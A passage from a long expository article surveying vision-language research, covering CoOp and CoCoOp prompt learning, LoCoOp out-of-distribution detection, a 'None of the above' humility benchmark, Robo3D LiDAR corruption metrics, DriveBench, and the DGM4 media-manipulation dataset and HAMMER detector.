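
vₘ(x) = vₘ + h(x)

The prompt for class i becomes tᵢ(x) = [v₁(x), …, v_M(x), cᵢ], and the rest of the calculation is the same as before. These were the average accuracies over the 11 datasets:

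| Method | Trained classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, hand-written prompts | 69.34% | 74.22% | 71.70% |
| CoOp | 82.69% | 63.22% | 71.66% |
| CoCoOp | 80.47% | 71.69% | 75.83% |

CoOp gained 13 points on the trained classes and lost 11 on the new ones. Its vectors are optimized only for the trained classes, so they can pick up context that separates those classes but misleads on others. On satellite images, accuracy rose from 56.48% to 92.19% for the trained classes and fell from 64.05% to 54.74% for the new ones. CoCoOp scored about two points lower than CoOp on trained classes and recovered most of the loss on new ones, though it still trailed plain CLIP on new classes in 7 of the 11 datasets. That comparison somewhat favours CLIP, because its developers had tuned the hand-written prompts using all the classes, including the ones treated as new here.

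The extra network makes CoCoOp larger, but size alone doesn't explain its advantage. A version of CoOp with 60 context vectors, which has nearly as many trainable parameters as CoCoOp, did worse on ImageNet's new classes than the version with four. CoCoOp is slower because it has to run the text encoder again for every image. It makes more sense than CoOp if users will add classes later, but CoOp is the better choice for a fixed list.

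### Few-shot adaptation since CoOp

Researchers are still trying to reduce this trade-off. ProGrad, a successor to CoOp, changes the prompt only in ways that agree with CLIP's general knowledge. *MSGCoOp* (2025) combines several learned prompts and uses descriptions from a large language model. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) lists prompt learning among the main ways of adapting CLIP to new domains, along with distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, and careful retraining of CLIP's weights.

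In the CoOp experiments, Zhou and colleagues retrained CLIP's image encoder on 16 images per ImageNet class, and accuracy fell from 58.18% to 18.28%. CLIPood, the best single method in a comparison by Teterwak and colleagues, also retrains the weights, but it uses larger training sets and averages the retrained weights with the originals. A developer can therefore preserve CLIP's knowledge without freezing the model.

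A simpler option is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features without any prompt. In the CoOp experiments it roughly matched CoOp on textures, satellite images, flowers and aircraft. It was much weaker with few examples, and on average it needed more than four images per class to match CLIP with hand-written prompts. It also performed badly on new styles. After training on ImageNet photographs, the linear probe scored 34.77% on sketches of the same classes, compared with 46.15% for CLIP without further training and 47.89% for CoOp. Nearly all of CoOp's accuracy on sketches was therefore already present in CLIP. These results are from CoOp's own developers and are several years old, but they make a linear classifier a sensible first attempt for specialised images when labels are plentiful and the style is stable.

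### From prompts to OOD detection and pathology

Atsuyuki Miyai, later a co-author of Jingkang Yang's, applied CoOp to OOD detection. In *LoCoOp*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) noticed that CoOp draws a class's text vector towards everything in the training image, including the background. A prompt for "dog" might then also match grass, so a photograph of a lawn could be mistaken for a known class.

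LoCoOp uses the background as a free supply of unknown examples. For each region of a training image, it ranks the 1,000 ImageNet classes by how well they match. If the correct class isn't in the top 200, LoCoOp treats the region as irrelevant and trains the prompt so that the region matches no class in particular. The training objective is

L = L_CoOp − 0.25 · H(p)

where L_CoOp is CoOp's usual loss and H(p) is the entropy of the region's class probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. With 16 images per class and the same detection score, LoCoOp reached an average AUROC of 93.52%, against 91.82% for CoOp. With one image per class the figures were 92.14% and 90.25%. The margins are small, and the tests used standard ImageNet collections of the kind that Bitterwolf and his co-authors found to be contaminated with known classes.

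Zhou's publication list at HKBU (Hong Kong Baptist University) includes a June 2025 journal paper on prompting vision foundation models to analyse pathology images. Its last author is Pong C. Yuen, Rui Shao's doctoral supervisor. The CoOp paper by Zhou and colleagues had 3,368 citations in Scopus as of 26 July 2026.

### Hong Kong and models that reason about images

Zhou is now an assistant professor of computer science at HKBU. In an interview for HKBU's *Meet Our Rising Stars*, he describes his main project as AI that can follow long videos and discuss them with a user in real time. His team has done preliminary work on live interaction and reasoning, and is still working on how much of the earlier video the system should keep in memory. The team also built Visionary-R1, which is trained with reinforcement learning to describe an image before reasoning about it, and DualMindVLM, which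 switches between quick and slow thinking depending on how hard the question is.

Zhou later returned to the question of when a model should decline to choose. He was corresponding author of *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia et al., 2025), which introduced a benchmark of 22,831 multiple-choice questions about the objects in images, their attributes and the relations between them. The last of the five options is always "None of the above", which is correct for 14.57% of the questions. Unsolvable Problem Detection reused an existing benchmark, whereas Tong and colleagues made their questions from the annotations of the Panoptic Scene Graph dataset, which came out of Yang's scene-graph work at NTU. GPT-4-Turbo drafted 41,843 questions, and four team members checked each one against its image and deleted 45% of them.

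In the current version of the study, the most accurate of 27 models, Gemini-3-Flash, answered 77.26% of the questions correctly. When "None of the above" was the right answer, Gemini-3-Flash chose that option only 51.78% of the time. Zhou's Visionary-R1 chose it 33.96% of the time. Cambrian, an older model, chose it 65.32% of the time, but also chose it for 28.64% of the questions that had a correct answer among the other options.

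Telling 20 of the models to be cautious mostly made them reject the options more often, whether or not one was correct. The share of correct rejections rose from 25.74% to 37.43%, but wrong rejections also rose, from 5.23% to 11.15%, and the models became no better at telling whether a correct option was present. Five people also answered a sample of the questions. When "None of the above" was correct, they chose it 67.5% of the time, while no model exceeded 52.5% on the same sample, though each person saw only eight such questions. The strongest models beat people on questions where one of the other options was correct, so people were not better at recognition in general.

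## Lingdong Kong and Rui Shao: corrupted 3D sensor data and manipulated media

Kong and Shao both worked on altered inputs. Kong wanted driving systems to give the right answer even when fog or a dirty sensor corrupts their data, so the models should disregard small changes in their input. Shao wanted models that detect doctored pictures or captions, which means looking for those small changes.

### LiDAR and the corruptions in Robo3D

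Many self-driving cars carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances using reflected laser pulses. Each sweep produces a point cloud, a set of points, each with a 3D position and the strength of the returning light. A semantic segmentation model labels every point as road, car, pedestrian and so on, while a 3D object detection model draws a box around each object.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, tested 34 models for these two tasks on damaged point clouds. (This Liu is Youquan Liu. Ziwei Liu is the last author.) They took recordings from four driving datasets, KITTI, SemanticKITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open, and simulated eight corruptions:

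| Corruption | Cause | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Droplets scatter and weaken the pulses | Weakens returns and adds false ones where the fog reflects more strongly |
| Wet ground | Water takes energy from the pulse | Deletes ground points too faint for the sensor |
| Snow | Flakes block or reflect the beams | Places random flakes in the beams' path |
| Motion blur | Bumps and sharp turns | Jitters the points |
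| Missing beams | Dust or insects on the sensor | Deletes 16, 32 or 48 of 64 beams |
| Crosstalk | Pulses from other cars' sensors | Moves a small random share of points a long way |
| Incomplete echo | Dark vehicles reflect little light | Deletes 75%, 85% or 95% of the points on vehicles |
| Cross-sensor | A different LiDAR unit | Deletes whole beams, then half of the remaining points |

Each corruption has a light, a moderate and a heavy version.

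### Corruption error and resilience rate

For segmentation, the underlying score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of points that are in both the prediction and the correct answer by the number in either, and then averages over the classes. Kong and colleagues derive two metrics from it. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are a model's scores at the three severity levels, its resilience rate compares them with its own score on clean data:

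RR = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃) / (3 × A_clean)

The corruption error compares the model's errors with those of a fixed baseline model, whose scores are B₁, B₂ and B₃:

CE = [(100 − A₁) + (100 − A₂) + (100 − A₃)] / [(100 − B₁) + (100 − B₂) + (100 − B₃)]

Suppose a model scores 60 on clean data and 50, 40 and 30 as fog thickens. Its resilience rate is 120/180, or 66.7%. If the baseline scores 45, 35 and 25 in the same fog, the model's corruption error is 180/195, or 92.3%. A corruption error below 100% means the model makes fewer errors than the baseline.

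The metrics can rank models differently. A weaker model that scores 40 on clean data and 38, 36 and 34 in fog has a resilience rate of 90% but a corruption error of 98.5%. Its score falls little because it was low to begin with, and the first model is still more accurate on average in the fog.

### What the benchmark found

Better results on clean data had not made models more robust to corrupted data. The segmentation baseline was MinkUNet, which divides space into small cubes called voxels. On SemanticKITTI, 2DPASS, GFNet and WaffleIron, three newer models that did well on clean data, had mean corruption errors of 106.1%, 108.7% and 109.5%. Models that flatten the point cloud into a 2D image generally did worse than those that use voxels. Kong and colleagues suggest that voxels help because they even out small displacements.

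These rankings depend heavily on the dataset. GFNet's corruption error on SemanticKITTI was 61.7% for motion blur and 198.9% for crosstalk. On nuScenes, whose sensor has half as many beams, it was 152.5% for motion blur and 45.3% for crosstalk. GFNet's mean error on nuScenes was 92.6%, the lowest of 12 models. The simulated crosstalk was also stronger on nuScenes, so the sensor may not be the only reason for these differences.

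The most effective remedy was data augmentation that combines parts of different scans. It cut the baseline's mean corruption error from 100% to 86.0% and raised its clean score from 62.8 to 69.2. Kong, Ziwei Liu and two co-authors developed LaserMix, one such method. The Robo3D team added random variation in voxel size and trained one network on thinned-out point clouds to match the output of another that received the full ones. This reduced the error to 83.2% but lowered the clean score by about a point. Most of the reduction in error therefore came from augmentation designed to improve clean scores.

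### Do simulated corruptions predict real failures?

Robo3D leaves out combined corruptions, such as snowfall over a wet road, and models that use both cameras and LiDAR. Its fog and snow follow physical models, but some of its other simulations are simpler than the real effects. For example, it simulates motion blur as random jitter, whereas a moving sensor skews the whole scan. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), from the same period, also relies on simulation and covers weather, measurement noise and changes of device.

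*Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues, 2026) compares results on Robo3D's simulated data with results on real recordings from Paris. FRNet, a model that Kong co-wrote, tied for the lowest mean corruption error on SemanticKITTI, at 99.5%, slightly below MinkUNet's 100%. When both models were trained on SemanticKITTI and tested on the Paris recordings, FRNet scored 3.4% mIoU and MinkUNet scored 33.3%.

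The Paris recordings came from a different LiDAR unit, the kind of change the cross-sensor corruption simulates. FRNet scored 51.1% on that corruption and MinkUNet 46.1%, the reverse of their order on the Paris recordings. This may be because the simulation deletes points but doesn't change the sensor's field of view.

The Paris data also included new streets and some rain, so the test didn't isolate the effect of the sensor. But nuScenes uses the same type of LiDAR as the Paris set, and after training on nuScenes the two models were much closer, at 28.5% for FRNet and 32.5% for MinkUNet. The change of sensor therefore probably explains much of FRNet's large drop. A simulated corruption can reveal a weakness, but a good score on it is poor evidence that a model will work on another car in another city. These results don't show how well simulated fog predicts failures in real fog, because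 nobody drove the same route in both clear and foggy weather.

### Answering driving questions without a picture

Kong also helped test vision-language models as driving assistants. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about road scenes. They tested 12 models with clean camera images, with images affected by 15 kinds of corruption, and with no visual information.

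Corruption barely changed most models' scores, but the team's tests with black images showed that stable scores were not always a sign of robustness. GPT-4o answered 59.0% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. Guessing would give about 33%. By Robo3D's formula, GPT-4o's resilience rate on black images would be 100.8%, so a model can get a perfect result because it makes little use of the images. Other models did depend on them, and the largest Qwen2-VL model's accuracy fell from 60.0% with clean images to 23.5% with black ones. People scored 93.3% with clean images, and their accuracy dropped sharply when the images were corrupted.

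A model could guess how an object was moving from details in the question, which included the camera and the object's position in its image. In the dataset behind DriveBench, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own movement were "going straight". Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but they also favoured examples that GPT-4o could interpret correctly, so comparing GPT-4o's scores with those of the other models isn't neutral.

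When a question mentioned the corruption, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 types. Some models then replied that the image was too damaged to tell. Such replies count as errors, though they may be the safest available. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the black-image check is easy to run and would work on any current system.

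### The RoboSense Challenge

The first track of the 2025 RoboSense competition was based on DriveBench. In *The RoboSense Challenge*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that 143 teams from 85 institutions in 16 countries registered for the competition's five tracks.

The winners scored 61.0% overall on driving questions with corrupted images, compared with 43.5% for the baseline. They did much better than the baseline on open-ended questions but worse on the final round's multiple-choice perception questions, with 53.1% against 78.6%. The runners-up scored 58.6% overall with a 72-billion-parameter model. The baseline model had 7 billion parameters, so size may account for part of the runners-up's lead over it.

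Another track tested whether a detector still works when the LiDAR is mounted elsewhere on the car. The best team raised mean average precision, a measure of how well a model finds and places objects, from 0.605 to 0.784. Its estimates of the objects' heading and speed were slightly worse than the baseline's, so a single overall score could hide a loss that matters for safety. In a third track, virtual robots moved through simulated buildings with people in them. The winning system collided with someone in 32.4% of the runs, compared with 39.2% for the baseline.

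### Kong in late 2026

According to his homepage, Kong was still working on his PhD as of November 2026 and was also an intern at Apple. His advisers are Ooi, Benoit Cottereau and Lai Xing Ng, who all co-wrote the RoboDepth benchmark paper. Liu did not co-write that paper, but Kong describes him on the homepage as a close collaborator.

Kong's recent work has largely shifted from models that interpret sensor data to world models, which generate or predict how a scene will develop, for example what a car's sensors would record if the car changed lanes. He led *WorldLens*, a benchmark for world models of driving, which a conference chose as one of 141 oral presentations from 16,092 submissions.

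### From edited faces to edited news

Shao's first NTU project on manipulation was SeqDeepFake, which appeared at a computer vision conference in 2022. Someone who doctors a portrait may change the eyes, then the nose, then the hair. In SeqDeepFake, a model has to list these changes in order, which gives more information than just labeling the image fake and could help to reverse the edits.

Shao, Wu and Liu (2023), in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, extended this to news photographs with captions. Their task and dataset are both called DGM4. For each image-caption pair, a model must output whether the pair is real or fake, which types of manipulation it contains, a box around any altered part of the image, and any altered words. If someone changes "celebrate" to "mourn" in the caption of a photograph of smiling politicians, the correct outputs are "fake", "text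 attribute", no box, and the word "mourn".

The dataset has about 230,000 pairs, based on material from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. Of these, 77,426 are untouched. The rest contain one or two of the following changes:

- **Face swap:** software replaces the largest face with a random celebrity's.
- **Face attribute:** software changes the expression, for example from a smile to anger.
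- **Text swap:** a caption about the same person from a different story replaces the original.
- **Text attribute:** a language model reverses the emotional tone of the wording.

Shao and his co-authors also blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded half of the images, because such damage can hide the traces of an edit. A detector for DGM4 therefore has to find manipulation despite the kind of corruption Kong studied.

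### How HAMMER works

HAMMER, the model Shao and colleagues built for the task, has separate encoders for the image and the caption, as CLIP does. It then compares the image and caption in two stages.

The "shallow" stage uses contrastive learning. For an image I with its genuine caption T⁺, the training loss is

L = −log [ exp(S(I, T⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(S(I, Tₖ⁻)/τ) ]

where S measures similarity and τ is a temperature, as in CLIP. The negative captions Tₖ⁻ include captions of other images, as usual, and also captions from manipulated pairs. Without those, a caption with one altered word might stay close to its photograph. HAMMER then combines each patch of the image with information from the caption, through a mechanism called cross-attention, and predicts the box around the altered face.

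In the "deep" stage, the words pass through several more layers of cross-attention with the image. HAMMER labels each word as genuine or altered, and uses a summary of the image-text pair to classify the pair as real or fake and identify which manipulations it contains. Detecting altered words comes last because it takes more context; for example, "mourn" is suspicious only when the face in the image is smiling.

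Shao and his co-authors compared HAMMER with two general vision-language models that they had adapted to the task:

| Model | Real or fake (accuracy) | Manipulation type (mAP) | Image region (IoU) | Altered words (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.40% | 66.00% | 49.51% | 32.03% |
| ViLT | 78.38% | 72.37% | 59.32% | 57.00% |
| HAMMER | 86.39% | 86.22% | 76.45% | 71.35% |

mAP is mean average precision over the manipulation types, IoU is the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, and F1 combines the share of flagged words that are altered with the share of altered words that HAMMER flags. About two-thirds of the dataset is fake, so a model that labeled everything fake would be roughly 66% accurate on a test set with the same mix.

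Comparing image and text helped HAMMER detect altered captions much more than altered images. Removing the caption lowered its AUROC on image forgeries only from 94.40% to 93.96%, while removing the image lowered its AUROC on text forgeries from 93.44% to 75.67%. Face-editing software apparently leaves enough traces in the picture to reveal the forgery, while an altered caption often reads normally by itself.

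### The objection that the fakes contradict themselves

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise DGM4 in *Beyond Artificial Misalignment* because its random changes often produce obvious contradictions that a competent forger would avoid, such as a picture of Donald Trump giving a speech with a caption about Joe Biden at a concert. They consider such fakes too easy to detect and unlike real disinformation.

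They built SAMM, a dataset of 260,970 image-caption pairs. After swapping a celebrity's face into a photograph, they used language models to put the new person's name in the caption. When they changed a facial expression, they added matching emotional language to the caption.

The objection is reasonable, but the results don't show that consistent fakes are harder to detect. HAMMER reached 92.43% accuracy on SAMM after training on it, compared with 86.39% on DGM4. HAMMER++, the version from *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation and Beyond* (2023), reached 92.26% on SAMM. One likely reason is that every fake in SAMM includes an edited face, which HAMMER can find without the caption. The added text can also be clumsy, as in a caption that describes a politician as "under a cloud due to his current sadness".

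Outside knowledge can help detect manipulation when the picture and caption agree. For example, someone who knows that Lionel Messi is a footballer has grounds to doubt a caption saying he won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Shen and colleagues gave their own detector facts about the people named in each caption, such as their occupation and achievements. Its accuracy rose from 91.00% without any outside knowledge to 94.66%.

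Other researchers have built on Shao's work. *D-SECURE* (2026) combines HAMMER with evidence from the web. *DGM4+* (2025) adds 5,000 pairs in which the people don't fit the background, a type of fake that DGM4 lacked. *MiD-VLM* (2026) uses that extension to train vision-language models, and still requires them to identify the misleading words. HAMMER is no longer the leading detector, but researchers still use DGM4's requirement that a detector point to what is wrong.

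### Shao's laboratory in Shenzhen

Shao is now a professor at the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus, where he runs the Orion Lab. Journals accepted extended versions of the DGM4 and SeqDeepFake papers in 2024, but most of the lab's newer work is on multimodal agents, which use a language model to interpret images and choose actions.

In a May 2025 CV, Shao (2025) lists SPA-Bench, a benchmark for agents that operate smartphones, and Optimus-1, an agent with a memory for long tasks. In one demonstration on the laboratory's *Research Projects* page, an agent has to look up the weather in Shenzhen on a phone and write the temperature in a file. The laboratory also works on robots for tasks such as folding a T-shirt or putting a toy in a drawer.
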